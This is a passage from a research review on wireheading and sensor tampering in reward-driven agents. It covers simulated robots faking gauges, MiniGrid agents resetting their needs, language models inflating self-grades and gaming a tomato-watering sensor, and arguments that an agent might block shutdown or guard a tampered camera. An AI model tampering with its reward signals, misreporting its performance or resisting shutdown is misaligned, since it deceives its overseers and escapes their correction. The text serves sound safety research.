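A battery robot of this kind would estimate its charge from the gauge, the time since its last recharge and the speed of its motors, then calculate its drive from that estimate. Its model predicts that the true charge will keep falling after it fakes the gauge. Without a living bonus, faking the gauge and then doing nothing therefore returns −0.36. Faking it and then recharging returns about 0.27, because the fake wastes a step. Recharging without faking the gauge returns 0.31 and is now the best plan.

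Hibbard also proved that the agent would not change its utility function to delude itself later. It makes a change only if the change is a strict improvement according to its present utility function. This result doesn't depend on model-based utility, so it also applies to the planners in the previous section.

In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2013) says he does not become a methamphetamine addict because he values his health and his wife, and can predict that addiction would make him stop valuing them. This is a natural explanation for refusing a first dose, but many people with addictions make the same prediction and take the drug anyway. An ideal agent always acts on its best plan, unlike the woman with the thalamic electrode.

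A utility function that refers to the state of the world can still favor a false gauge reading, because the reading is part of that state. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2016) makes Hibbard's argument precise by dividing the state into the delusion (what the agent has done to its own sensors) and everything else. If utility ignores the delusion, states that differ only in the delusion have the same utility, so the agent has no reason to create one. But a designer could also write a utility function that scores a state by the reward the agent would see in it, and an agent with that function would delude itself. The robot's model could contain both "the battery is full" and "the gauge reads full", and the designer has to make sure that the utility function refers to the first.

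Everitt and colleagues add that, in practice, the reward function has to read the agent's beliefs correctly, and further training can change how the agent stores them. Suppose one version of a model represents 90 per cent confidence in a full battery as (0.9, 0.1), and a later version as (0.1, 0.9). A reward function written for the earlier version would reward an empty battery in the later one.

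They also consider basing reward on the agent's whole history of actions and observations. The reward function could then withhold reward from a robot that had tampered with its gauge, even if the gauge read "full". In principle, such a function exists for any task that some fixed rule of behaviour can reliably carry out. But the simplest way to build one is to reward only that behaviour, and a designer who already knew the right behaviour could program it directly.

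An agent that is unsure what it should value can also mislead itself by tampering with its sensor. In an example from Everitt and Hutter, a chess-playing agent thinks it two-thirds likely that losing is worth −1 and one-third likely that losing is worth +1. It can also play to a neutral result, which is worth 0 in either case. Its current beliefs give losing an average value of −1/3, so it should avoid losing. But if it plans to lose on purpose and set its reward sensor to 1, it expects a value of 1, because the false reward will convince it that losing is good. A homeostatic agent that had to learn its own setpoint could make the same mistake by arranging evidence for the setpoint that is easiest to reach.

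Everitt and Hutter propose letting the agent take an action only if the rewards it expects to see afterwards match the rewards it would expect given its uncertainty about what is valuable. Setting the sensor to 1 fails this test, because the agent would be certain of seeing a 1 but would still see only a one-third chance that losing deserves a 1. In a toy simulation with 20 states, an ordinary reward-maximising agent always chose a state with a false maximum reward. Under most settings, the restriction permitted only actions that led to states with an undistorted sensor. The proof covers only a single action followed by a single reward, so it doesn't establish what happens when an agent acts repeatedly, as a homeostatic agent must.

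### A model learned from the same sensor

Hibbard's remedy assumes that the agent has an accurate model. He acknowledges this and says that an agent with a bad model will fail in much simpler ways than wireheading, like a person who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer. But a model can be accurate about everything the agent has observed so far and still be wrong about tampering.

Suppose the robot learns its model entirely from the gauge. It could learn a model in which the gauge measures a hidden quantity, the charge, or a simpler model that contains only the gauge reading. Without tampering, both models predict the same readings, so no amount of ordinary data can distinguish them. Their predictions differ only for what happens after the robot fakes the reading. A robot with the simpler model would then believe that it had a full battery, so its utility function would assign high utility to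 the result, even though the function applies to the model and not directly to the latest reading.

Training may even favour the simpler model. Everitt and colleagues point out that training a model to predict observations encourages it to track a hidden fact only if some future observation could reveal that fact. If the gauge is stuck permanently at "full" and the robot observes nothing else, the robot's true charge no longer helps to predict anything. In another of their grid worlds, the agent can cover part of its camera's view with fake diamonds. The remedy can work there because the agent starts with a clear view and can later remove the fakes, so remembering where the real diamonds are helps the model predict what the agent will see.

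*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020) describes the same ambiguity in an agent whose reward is a number that a person types at a keyboard. The agent might learn that its reward depends on the person's satisfaction, or that it depends on whatever number someone enters. An agent that averages over its possible models would benefit from trying to take control of the keyboard, because the result would show which model was right.

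The paper's alternative is an agent that judges each plan by the worst result any of its plausible models predicts. For the battery robot without a bonus, faking and then recharging returns 0.40 if drive follows the gauge and about 0.27 if it follows the charge. Recharging honestly returns 0.31 either way. A robot that averages the two models will fake the gauge if it gives the gauge model more than about one-third of the weight. A pessimistic robot leaves the gauge alone because the worst result is about 0.27 for faking and 0.31 for recharging honestly.

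Pessimism helps only if the correct model is among those the agent takes seriously. If every model a robot considers equates its charge with the gauge reading, pessimism gives it no reason to leave the gauge alone. It needs evidence from outside the gauge, such as a second voltmeter or the slowing of its motors, much as an animal needs a signal from its gut to correct a misleading taste. The evidence also has to be hard for the robot to fake, because if its utility function relied on two faulty models instead of one, it would have a reason to tamper with both sensors.

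## Simulated agents offered a drug or a way to reset their needs

A learning agent may tamper with its sensors more or less often than an ideal agent would. Researchers have simulated learning agents that can take a drug that does them no good, reset their own needs, or hide a problem from a sensor.

### Simulated drugs

In *Emergence of Addictive Behaviors in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Behzadan, Yampolskiy and Munir (2018) added a drug to the video game Snake. The player steers a snake around a grid to eat seeds. Each seed makes the snake one cell longer, and the game ends when it hits a wall or its own body. In one version, the drug gave 1.5 times a seed's reward and added four cells to the snake. In another, it gave six times a seed's reward and added eight cells. In the baseline version, the drug did nothing.

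Agents that could earn reward from the drug scored lower than the baseline agents, and their scores levelled off while the baseline agents were still improving. But they ate only slightly more drugs than seeds, and the difference was not significant. An agent that headed for whichever item was nearer would eat a similar mix. The lower scores are also hard to interpret, because a longer snake is harder to steer and the drug didn't lengthen the snake in the baseline condition.

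Behzadan and colleagues also derived a condition that should guarantee addiction, which they define as the pursuit of short-term reward at the expense of the long-term total:

(k − 1) / γ > n² − L

Here k is the drug's reward relative to a seed's, γ the discount factor, n the width of the grid and L the snake's starting length. They chose the strongest drug to satisfy this condition, but it doesn't. The left side is (6 − 1) / 0.9, or about 5.6, and the right side is 64 − 4 = 60. To satisfy the condition, the drug would have to be worth more than 55 seeds. Under a second condition, it would also have to add more than 55 cells, so a single dose would almost fill the board. The first condition is sufficient but not necessary, so agents could still become addicted to a drug that doesn't meet it, but the experiment didn't test the condition. The experiment also didn't test Redish's model of addiction,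 because the drug was only a larger reward and didn't produce a surge that learning can't cancel.

A simulated sea slug shows more of the course of an addiction. *Simple Aesthetic Sense and Addiction Emerge in Neural Relations of Cost-Benefit Decision* (Gribkova, Catanho and Gillette, 2020) describes ASIMOV, a forager modelled on the circuits that a predatory sea slug uses to decide whether to approach prey. ASIMOV can eat harmless prey, noxious prey or a drug that gives a large reward but no nutrition. Each has its own smell, which ASIMOV learns to associate with reward. Repeated doses of the drug have less effect because a connection in the reward circuit weakens with use. When the doses stop, ASIMOV's experience of reward turns negative.

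The forager usually ate its first dose by accident, while trying to eat nearby prey, and then took the drug more and more often. As its reward circuit adapted, it swung between high reward and brief withdrawal. When the researchers removed the drug, the forager went into a longer withdrawal and ate both kinds of prey less selectively. When they brought the drug back without its reward, the forager quickly resumed eating it and slowed down only as its learned association between the drug's smell and reward faded. Craving outlasts withdrawal in this model because the reward circuit recovers while that association remains.

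Gribkova and colleagues wrote the weakening connection into the program, so desensitisation and withdrawal are closer to assumptions than findings. The forager's poor nutrition follows less directly from the program. The drug's reward doesn't depend on how well fed the forager is, and high reward reduces the influence of hunger on its choices. A forager with plenty of the drug therefore neglects its food.

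Prasad (2026), in *A Transdiagnostic Space of Disorder-Like Phenotypes in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, varied the size of a drug's reward. The agents had a goal to reach, but the drug, a tile elsewhere, paid a bonus that they could collect repeatedly. In a grid world, the share of time they spent on this tile rose from zero with no bonus to 0.76 with the largest one. In a three-dimensional world, seen as raw images, the share was zero with no bonus and 0.63, 0.78 and 0.74 with three increasing bonuses. When Prasad removed the bonus and continued training the worst-affected agents in the grid world, they stopped going to the tile.

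These agents could collect more reward by staying on the tile, because the bonus never shrinks and the goal is rewarded only once. Staying was therefore not a mistake, and this kind of farming has nothing to do with the agent's internal state. Prasad had a similar problem with a bonus for returning to a checkpoint, which agents either ignored or collected in an endless loop. After Prasad halved the bonus at each return, which limited the total, the agents returned more moderately. A homeostatic reward has a limited total without any such adjustment, so it might be expected to avoid these loops too.

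### A reset for three needs

Metoyer tested whether such a limit protects a learning agent. The agents had to solve puzzles in MiniGrid, a collection of small grid worlds for testing learning algorithms. In DoorKey-8x8, the agent picks up a key, unlocks a door and walks to a goal within 640 steps. In KeyCorridorS3R1, it picks up a key, unlocks a door and picks up a ball within 270 steps. Success earns up to 1 point, slower solutions earn less, and failure earns nothing.

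Metoyer also gave the agents three needs: to see new views, to pick things up and to open doors. Each need is a number between 0 and 1 with a setpoint of zero. It starts at 0.5 and grows by a fixed amount at every step. A new view lowers the first need by 0.1, while picking something up or opening a door brings the matching need to zero. Drive is the sum of the squares of the three needs, so it starts at 3 × 0.5² = 0.75, and the agent earns homeostatic reward when drive falls. Picking up the key early, for example, earns about 0.25. By the identity for homeostatic reward, the total for an episode can't exceed the starting drive of 0.75.

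The agents had seven actions, one of which normally did nothing. In some runs, Metoyer made this action reset all three needs to zero. An agent that uses it on the first step collects the whole 0.75. Later resets bring reward only for the drive that has built up since the last one.

The agents learned by proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used algorithm that lets an agent act for a while, estimates how much better or worse each action turned out than expected, and makes the better actions slightly more likely. It often normalises these estimates, rescaling them to the same average and spread in every batch of experience. Each run lasted about two million steps. Metoyer counted a run as solved if the agent's success rate averaged at least 90 per cent over the last tenth of training.

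| Task | Growth of each need per step | Normalisation | Solved without the reset | Solved with the reset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey | 1/160 | on | 20 of 20 | 1 of 20 |
| DoorKey | 1/160 | off | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| DoorKey | 1/40 | on | 11 of 20 | 1 of 20 |
| DoorKey | 1/40 | off | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| KeyCorridor | 1/160 | on | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |

Across the four DoorKey settings, agents solved the task in 71 of 80 runs without the reset and in 2 of 80 with it.

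The failed agents' behaviour stayed close to random, and they did not become fixated on the reset. At the end of training in DoorKey, their entropy, a measure of how evenly an agent spreads its choices, was between 1.84 and 1.94, against a maximum of 1.95 for seven actions. An agent that acts at random uses the reset on 14 per cent of steps. These agents used it on 6 or 10 per cent of steps when needs grew slowly, depending on normalisation, and on 27 or 19 per cent when needs grew faster. They picked up the key in 73 to 92 per cent of episodes but opened the door in 14 to 17 per cent.

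Metoyer calls this result wireheading, which is slightly misleading. Olds's rats went out of their way to get the current, whereas most of these agents easily hit the reset by chance and never learned much else. Metoyer accepts that it is safer to say that PPO fails to learn the task than that it learns to tamper. When Metoyer replayed the trained agents on 200 DoorKey layouts, they still collected 93 to 96 per cent of the 0.75 reward available from resets.

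### A failure of learning

An ideal agent with the same reward would have solved the task. An agent that doesn't reach the goal can't earn more than 0.75 in an episode, however it uses the reset. Suppose an agent resets its needs at once and then solves DoorKey in 17 steps, the median length of the shortest solution. With Metoyer's discount factor of 0.99, it earns 0.75 for the reset and about 0.82 for the goal. If its needs grow by 1/160 per step, it loses at most about 0.03 as they return, so it earns at least 1.54 overall.

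Metoyer checked this by computer on 200 layouts of each task. At every setting where agents had the reset, the best solution tried returned at least 1.46 on every layout, nearly twice the maximum for an agent that fails. It used the reset once or twice, at the start and sometimes again just before the goal. In the grid world of *AIXIjs*, by contrast, an agent's best plan is to replace its reward with an enormous number.

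The check assumes that the agent can see the whole map, while the real agents saw only a 7-by-7 patch. The restricted view probably doesn't explain their failure, because agents without the reset had the same view and learned to solve DoorKey in about 20 steps. An agent that had learned this could ignore the reset and still earn more than 0.75.

The agents failed even though almost all of them found the goal. Of the 80 DoorKey agents with a reset, 79 reached it at least once, typically after about 27,000 of the two million steps. Metoyer had expected many of them to partly learn the task and then abandon it for the reset, but only 7 of the 77 that reached the goal and later failed did so. The rest seem to have reached the goal by chance and learned little from it.

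### Why the agents may have failed

Metoyer suggests an explanation but has not tested it. An agent that acts at random resets its needs about once every seven steps, which earns it nearly all the homeostatic reward available. It can then learn little from that reward except when to use the reset. The agent is rewarded for the goal only rarely, and in a normalised batch the frequent rewards from resets may mask that signal. The timing of resets did change during training. After 200,000 steps with normalisation on, the agents reset on 25 per cent of steps with slow needs and 71 per cent with fast ones. These rates later fell to 6 and 27 per cent.

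The reset also removes the guidance that the needs normally provide. Without the reset, an agent earns about 0.25 for picking up the key and a similar amount for opening the door, and both bring it closer to the goal. If the agent resets its needs every seven steps, a need that grows by 1/160 per step reaches only about 0.04, and picking up the key earns about 0.002. Metoyer also found that agents whose needs grew back learned DoorKey no faster than agents whose needs stayed down once relieved, so the needs seem to help by rewarding the key and the door once each.

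The loss of guidance explains why agents with a reset did worse than agents with needs and no reset, but not why they did worse than agents with no needs. With normalisation on, agents trained on the task reward alone solved DoorKey in 11 of 20 runs, while agents with slow needs and a reset solved it in 1 of 20. In KeyCorridor, the figures were 20 and 0. The resettable needs therefore made learning harder, as we would expect if the reward for meeting needs competes with the task reward. With normalisation off, we can't tell from DoorKey whether resettable needs do harm, because agents trained on the task reward alone never solved it.

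Similar failures have occurred in other learning agents. Metoyer cites an experiment by Burda and colleagues in which an agent earned unlimited reward for observations it couldn't predict and could change the channel on a television. The television greatly slowed its learning of the real task, though some agents still succeeded. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) studied language models in text versions of grid worlds. As Metoyer describes the results, reinforcement learning locked the models into strategies that earned reward locally before they found safer ones. Encouraging more varied behaviour a little had no effect, and encouraging it a lot made training unstable.

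Metoyer used essentially one configuration of PPO, apart from switching normalisation on and off. It included a small bonus for varied behaviour, to encourage exploration. If an agent acting at random already gets nearly all the homeostatic reward, even a small bonus might keep it acting at random. Metoyer didn't test other bonus sizes, learning rates or algorithms, so the collapse may be specific to this learner.

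Metoyer's record of predictions is another reason to be cautious about the explanation. Metoyer wrote down predictions before each of the four main rounds of experiments and later grouped them into 23 hypotheses, 9 of which failed. Metoyer correctly predicted that the reset would stop agents from solving the task, but several of the failed hypotheses were about why agents behave as they do. Two of these were that growing needs speed up learning by creating urgency and that normalisation makes agents use the reset more obsessively.

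### A price on each reset

Metoyer then charged agents for each reset in DoorKey, with slow needs and normalisation on.

| Price per reset | Solved | Share of steps spent on resets | Median episode length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 of 20 | 6.1% | 635 steps |
| 0.01 | 3 of 20 | 4.3% | 627 steps |
| 0.1 | 20 of 20 | 1.0% | 35 steps |
| 1 | 20 of 20 | 0% | 22 steps |

Metoyer had predicted that only 3 of 20 agents would solve the task with a penalty of 0.1 for using the reset. All 20 solved it, although they learned more slowly than agents without a reset, and seven still used the reset at least once per episode on average.

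In a smaller version of DoorKey with only two of the needs, an ideal agent stops using the reset when the penalty for using it exceeds 0.0114. At a penalty of 0.01, it resets once at the start and then walks to the goal. The trained agents used the reset about 27 times per episode at that penalty and rarely reached the goal.

The reset penalty at which random behaviour starts to lose reward overall may matter more to a learner. A random agent resets on one step in seven, so with a discount factor of 0.99, its discounted penalties over a full episode total about 14 times the penalty for one reset. At a penalty of 0.01, the total is 0.14, much less than the roughly 0.75 the agent collects from its needs. At 0.1, the total is 1.43, so the agent loses reward overall. The break-even penalty is about 0.05.

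Metoyer tested no penalties for using the reset between 0.01 and 0.1, so the results can't show which threshold matters. Testing a penalty of 0.03 would help, because an ideal agent would no longer use the reset but a random one would still benefit from it. If trained agents still failed at that penalty, it would support the idea that they get stuck because random behaviour is already beneficial.

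### Needs chosen by a computer search

A designer might hope to find needs that are harder to spoil. Metoyer (2026), in *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut*, ran a computer search for useful ones. Each candidate reward had four needs, which the agent could relieve by seeing a new view, picking something up, dropping it, or operating a door or box. The search adjusted how much each need counted, how far each event relieved it and how fast it grew back. Two search methods each tried 120 candidates, training agents on DoorKey and one other puzzle.

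The reward selected by the more sophisticated method helped agents learn both puzzles and a third that the search hadn't used. Metoyer then retrained agents on DoorKey with this reward. They solved the puzzle in all 20 runs when they had no reset available, but in only 4 of 20 when they had one. By the end of training, agents with the reset used it on 7.9 per cent of steps, again less often than chance.

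In this reward, the needs to pick up, drop and open never grow back. A single reset wipes out the reward for the key and the door for the rest of the episode, so the agent loses guidance even faster than with the original needs. The search couldn't have avoided this, because its training environments contained no reset. Metoyer recommends including in them the exploits that a designer can anticipate.

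The follow-up gives weaker evidence that having resettable needs is worse than having no needs. Agents trained on the task reward alone solved DoorKey in 8 of 20 runs, and agents that could reset their needs solved it in 4 of 20, but the two groups had different random seeds. The follow-up also used the same PPO configuration, so it doesn't show whether other learners would fail.

### Farming the key

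In DoorKey, an agent can also repeatedly drop the key and pick it up again, relieving the same need each time. Among agents without a reset and with normalisation on, none did this when needs grew by 1/160 per step, but 4 of 20 did at a growth rate of 1/60, 9 at 1/40 and 18 at 1/30. No agent did this with normalisation off. In KeyCorridor, agents picked up the key repeatedly early in training, but almost all had stopped by the end.

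These agents lost reward by farming. An agent that repeatedly picks up the key keeps one need low while the other two rise towards 1, so drive ends near 2 and the total homeostatic reward for the episode is about 0.75 − 2 = −1.25. At the fastest growth rate, 1/20, Metoyer measured totals between −1.27 and −1.54 among agents that farmed.

For comparison, Metoyer trained agents with a fixed bonus for each event and no penalty for growing needs. All 20 agents farmed the bonus, with about 297 pickups per episode, even with normalisation off. Farming gave these agents a net gain in reward. It gave no such gain under the homeostatic reward, but agents still farmed under some settings.

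Metoyer suspected that farming became established before agents found the goal, and tested this by starting some agents in the same room as the goal early in training. Of these 20 agents, 10 farmed, compared with 9 of 20 that started in the usual place, so farming didn't decrease. The cause is still unknown.

### Needs without a body

The reset counts as input tampering, but it could equally represent a meal, because the needs are counters in a program with no separate true level that a reset could leave unchanged. The same code that sets a hunger counter to zero could represent a false reading or a full stomach. An agent also doesn't die if its counters rise. The experiment can show that easy homeostatic reward stops a learner from mastering another task, but not whether an agent would falsify its sensors at the expense of its body.

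To separate the two, a simulation needs a true internal variable, a sensor reading that the agent can change independently, and death when the true variable runs out. No published study seems to have all three. *Surprise! Using Physiological Stress for Allostatic Regulation Under the Active Inference Framework* (2024) comes close. Its agent has an energy level with a setpoint of 0.7 and a separate hunger signal, "tummy rumble", for when energy falls below that level. The agent dies if its energy reaches zero. But it can only eat, play or explore, so it can't silence the signal without eating.

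*Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) describes simulated robots that have a faulty sensor but no homeostatic needs, so they aren't trying to keep an internal variable near a setpoint. In one task, a legged robot's motion sensor malfunctions when the robot moves fast and hits the ground hard, which adds a large bonus to its reward. The researchers excluded this bonus when measuring performance, to separate what the robot did from the faulty reading. By that measure, a robot trained on the faulty reward did worse than one trained without the bonus.

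In *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, Osei (2026) describes an agent that moves around a small grid with four pieces of dirt. It can carry each piece to a bin or hide it under a rug, and a sensor counts the cells that don't look dirty. An agent trained on the sensor's reading scored 23 out of a possible 24 without putting any dirt in the bin.

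Osei then added a penalty for covering dirt and for still carrying a piece at the end of an episode. The new agent covered nothing and delivered two of the four pieces. Osei describes it as no longer ending episodes with a piece in hand, but Osei's own results show that it finished the test still carrying a third piece. The penalty doesn't explain all of the improvement, because half of each training batch came from demonstrations of honest cleaning. In an earlier version that lost these demonstrations, the agent slipped back towards its old behaviour. Osei also used only one layout of the grid.

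Osei's and Metoyer's penalties both require the program to recognise every act of tampering. This is easy in a simulation, because the programmer defines the action in advance. A robot that found an unexpected way to alter its battery gauge would incur no penalty.

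## Homeostatic goals as a safety proposal

Some researchers hope that the choice of goal can give more general protection than penalties for tampering. An AI system designed to seek enough of each thing, instead of as much as possible, would have less to gain from extreme actions, including extreme ways of corrupting its own reward.

### The case for bounded needs

The proposal responds to a worry about maximisers. Designers can rarely write down exactly what people want, and an agent that maximises a slightly wrong measure can do great harm, even if the measure works well in ordinary conditions. The usual thought experiment is a machine that turns everything it can reach into paperclips.

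Animals mostly don't behave like this. In *BioBlue*, Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) point out that maximising a homeostatic quantity harms the need the animal was trying to meet, as well as its other needs. Too much water is poisonous even to an animal that was thirsty. A reward that falls once the level passes the setpoint therefore gives the agent a reason to stop.

Suppose a designer wants 100 units of water in a reservoir but mistakenly sets the setpoint to 120. The agent overfills the reservoir by 20 units and stops, whereas an agent that maximizes water eventually floods the valley. A setpoint limits the damage from choosing the wrong amount, but not from choosing the wrong variable to regulate.

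Having several needs also helps, because a squared drive makes the largest deficit the most urgent. Suppose an agent has deficits of 6 and 4 and can remove 6 units in total. If the penalty is the sum of the deficits, every split leaves 4 units and scores the same. If the designer then mistakenly weights the first need 10 per cent more heavily, the agent removes all 6 units from the first deficit and leaves the second at 4. With squared deficits, the best split leaves 2 units of each, and the same mistake changes this only to about 1.9 and 2.1.

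Some goals, such as earning money, have no natural setpoint. For these, Pihlakas and Kuriakose recommend diminishing returns, so that each extra unit is worth less than the one before. This encourages balance between goals, but it never gives the agent a reason to stop.

Advocates also expect a homeostatic agent to rest once it has met its needs, which should make it easier to interrupt. This requires all its goals to be bounded. *Interoceptive machine framework* (Candia-Rivera, 2026) proposes subtracting a homeostatic penalty from an ordinary task reward, and suggests that success at the task then couldn't make up for serious internal instability. But if the task reward can grow without limit and the penalty can't, enough success will outweigh any instability.

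### What a bound leaves open

An agent at its setpoint may still have work to do if it isn't certain that it will stay there. When drive is the squared distance from the setpoint:

expected drive = (setpoint − expected level)² + variance of the level

An agent whose level is right on average but varies with a standard deviation of 1 has an expected drive of 1. It can reduce this by measuring more often, hoarding supplies or keeping people away. An agent whose only goal is to have exactly 100 paperclips in a bin might count them all day and build a wall around the bin. It can gain only a little, but that is enough reason to build the wall if doing so has no downside for the agent.

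Other needs, or a penalty for effort, would make the wall less attractive. Critics answer that the agent could copy its program, delete those needs from the copy and leave the copy to build the wall. A designer could hold the agent responsible for what the copy does by including the side effects among the agent's needs. This helps only with side effects the designer has foreseen, and bounded goals were supposed to make such foresight less important.

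A bound does reduce an agent's reason to protect a false reading. Consider again the battery robot that has faked a full gauge at a true charge of 60. If an engineer repaired the gauge, the robot would lose 0.40 as its drive jumped, and one step later it could start recharging, which returns 0.31. With a discount factor of 0.9, the repair costs it:

0.40 − 0.9 × 0.31 = 0.12

With a discount factor of 0.99, the loss is only about 0.01. By comparison, a maximiser that gets 1 per step from tampering and 0.8 from honest work loses 2 if it can never tamper again and its discount factor is 0.9, and 20 if the factor is 0.99. Raising the discount factor therefore weakens the homeostatic robot's incentive to keep its false gauge, but strengthens the maximiser's incentive to keep tampering.

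This advantage disappears if the robot earns a bonus for staying alive and the engineer would respond to tampering by switching it off. The robot could then lose a large amount of future reward, which the ceiling on homeostatic reward had prevented. With a bonus of 0.05 per step, a robot that is switched off would lose about 0.5 in future bonuses at a discount factor of 0.9 and about 5 at 0.99.

Adaptive setpoints are another weakness. A designer might want them because batteries age and conditions change. Suppose the setpoint moves a tenth of the way towards the current reading each day, and the robot stays at a charge of 60. Its setpoint falls from 100 to 96 after one day and to about 74 after ten, so most of its drive disappears even though its battery is no fuller. In the cocaine model of Keramati and colleagues, the setpoint moves the other way, so the agent's need grows.

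Limits on the setpoint restrict both kinds of drift. If the setpoint can move only between 90 and 100, the robot at 60 always has a deficit of at least 30. But the designer has to choose the limits well, and an agent that controls the reading can still push the setpoint to whichever limit suits it.

### Mortal agents and care for others

*The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* (Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues, 2025) aims for homeostatic agents that care about others as well as stop when they have enough. It proposes building agents that the world can damage and that will die unless they maintain themselves. Such an agent would try to stay within its safe range and keep its options open for as long as possible.

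They measure those options by empowerment, the variety of future states that an agent can bring about by its actions. An agent that can reliably reach any of 8 states has an empowerment of log₂ 8, or 3 bits. A dead agent can't change its state, so its empowerment is zero.

Other agents can increase these options. Suppose a robot can reach 8 states alone (3 bits) but 64 with a working partner (6 bits). If the partner breaks down, repairing it is worth 3 bits to the robot. Christov-Moore and colleagues also suggest that because an agent can predict and coordinate with reliable partners much as it does with its own body, it may come to treat them as part of itself. It would then protect them as part of protecting itself.

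The argument depends heavily on the agent needing others. If two robots compete for one charger, the same calculation can favour disabling the rival. Christov-Moore and colleagues reply that such behaviour often backfires over long periods, because cooperation opens up more options than rivalry. That may be true among equals, but one of the uses they have in mind is eldercare, and a bedridden patient adds very little to what a robot can do.

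Yoshida and Man's food-sharing simulations suggest that vulnerability alone doesn't make agents help each other. Their agents could starve, but seeing a partner's hunger did not make them share. They shared only when the partner's deficit directly affected their own internal state. The designer had to build in that connection, and in a physical robot it would depend on one more sensor that the robot might tamper with.

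The proposal also conflicts with the simpler argument for bounded needs. Empowerment has no setpoint, so more control over the future is always better. Christov-Moore and colleagues accept that it includes a drive for self-preservation. An agent that rests once its needs are met may be easy to switch off, but one built to avoid irreversible states has a strong reason to prevent shutdown.

### Whether a trained agent values its reward

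The argument so far assumes that agents pursue reward, but Alex Turner's 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target* argues that training need not produce such agents. Reward strengthens whatever processes in the agent led to it. A robot rewarded for recharging may learn to seek chargers without having a concept of reward. If it has never faked its gauge reading, training has never strengthened that behavior. If it can foresee that faking the reading would train it to stop seeking chargers, it may refuse to do so, much as a person may refuse heroin to avoid addiction.

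Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of brain-like AI, similarly considers wireheading possible but not inevitable. In his account, brains attach value to the thoughts and plans that seem to have led to reward, so people come to want food or friends rather than the reward signal itself. They may also want to feel good, but this is usually one desire among many.

Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne argued the opposite in 2022. They imagine a box that displays a number showing how well the world is going, and a camera that reads the number and sends it to an agent as reward. The agent can't tell from ordinary experience whether its reward depends on the number on the box or the number the camera sees. It can find out by holding a card marked "1" in front of the camera. If the test takes little effort and the agent is good at forming hypotheses and planning, it will probably try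 the card. It will then have a reason to keep the card there and to stop anyone from removing it.

The disagreement is mainly about what kind of agent training produces. Cohen and colleagues assume an agent that plans to maximise future reward and has no strong bias towards the designer's interpretation of reward. Turner describes agents shaped by rewards they have already received. Cohen and colleagues' assumption better fits a system that picks actions by predicting its own reward, while Turner's description better fits one that has simply learned what to do. A capable system could do both.

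Homeostatic reward weakens one of Cohen and colleagues' assumptions, that the agent would lose little reward by running the test compared with what it might gain. The battery robot can gain at most 0.09 over honest recharging, so even a modest loss from the test would deter it. For the agent choosing between rewards of 1 and 0.8 per step, the possible gain is 2 or 20.

If Turner is right, however, we can also infer little from the ceiling on reward about what a trained agent will want. Suppose a robot trains in a building with one charger and never has a chance to overcharge. It could learn to value access to chargers in general, and later try to secure as many as possible. It needs to overcharge sometimes during training to learn that it can have too much charge.

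### Language models asked to keep quantities in range

*BioBlue* is a set of four simple tasks that test whether language models respect limits that have been explained to them. Pihlakas and Kuriakose used GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, both small models from 2024. Each model had ten runs of 100 steps. At every step, the model received the current levels, its rewards and the full history, and answered with the amounts to consume.

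In one task, each model had to keep a single level near a target while random changes pushed the level up or down. The model earned 1 point per unit consumed. At every step when the level was more than 10 units from the target, the model lost points equal to ten times the distance. Both models mostly succeeded.

With two such levels, each with a target of 100, both models sometimes raised one of them far above its target. In one run, GPT-4o mini managed both levels sensibly for about 40 steps, then kept raising the second until it was more than 200 units too high. In another, it consumed increasing amounts and finished 10,978 units above the target. At step 99 of that run, it earned 325 points for consumption and lost about 110,000 for the excess.

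This behaviour wasn't reward hacking, because it lost reward under the rules the model was shown. It also wasn't sensor tampering, because the model could change a reading only by changing the level.

Diminishing returns were not enough either. In another task, models divided 10 units per step between two growing totals, and the reward for each total rose with its logarithm. Claude 3.5 Haiku finished one run with totals of 1,076 and 154. By the benchmark's formula, it earned about 254 points from harvesting, while an even split would have earned about 337. A separate penalty for imbalance had reached 460 points per step by the end. When Pihlakas and Kuriakose told the models to balance the totals, performance improved, but failures still occurred.

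The paper gives examples rather than failure rates, so it shows that models can drift but not how often they do. Newer and larger models may do better. Pihlakas and Kuriakose described the rewards in a prompt and did not train the models on them. The results are therefore a warning about giving a language model bounded goals in words, but only weak evidence about agents that learn from homeostatic reward.

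Pihlakas and Kuriakose suggest that a model may start copying its recent answers, so that a few increases in a row become a pattern. They also suggest that models default to maximising when unsure. Hiding the history would help separate these explanations, and the model could still do the task because the current levels contain enough information. If it still drifted without earlier answers to copy, the first explanation would be wrong.

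### Models rewarded by their own grades

In Africa and Ting's self-grading experiment, the reward did change the models. Each training run had 500 rounds, which cycled through 100 examples. When the model's own grade was the reward, it exceeded the outside score by 0.92 for summaries but only about 0.20 for judging whether a film review was positive. Africa and Ting suggest that inflating the grade becomes advantageous sooner on ambiguous tasks because honest work is less certain to get a high reward.

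Africa and Ting scored summaries by ROUGE, which measures how much of the wording matches a reference summary. A good summary in different words can get a low score, so part of the gap between the grades and the ROUGE scores may come from ROUGE measuring wording rather than quality. This can't easily explain why the gap was larger when the grade controlled the reward, since they scored both groups the same way.

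A model can inflate the grades it gives itself and still do the task. Mistral-7B got about 75 per cent of arithmetic problems right while overgrading itself, like the battery robot that fakes its gauge and recharges anyway. Someone who checked only the model's task performance could miss the inflation.

The self-grade had no setpoint, so the experiment doesn't directly test a homeostatic reward. It does show a limit of the ceiling on such rewards, which is that it applies to each episode separately, while training consists of many. If faking a reading earned 0.40 once per episode, 500 episodes would reward it 500 times, and training can turn even a small gain per episode into a habit.

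### Language models in grid worlds

Çağatan and Zhao gave four language models text versions of small grid worlds designed to test AI safety. One of these worlds, Tomato Watering, tests for sensor tampering. The agent should water tomato plants, but it can use a bucket to make every plant look watered. The models played 100 episodes of up to 50 steps each.

| Model | Reward from what the agent saw | Reward for plants actually watered |
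|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 10.7 | 3.6 |
| GPT-5-mini | 13.3 | 3.4 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 7.8 | 3.8 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 5.0 | 5.0 |
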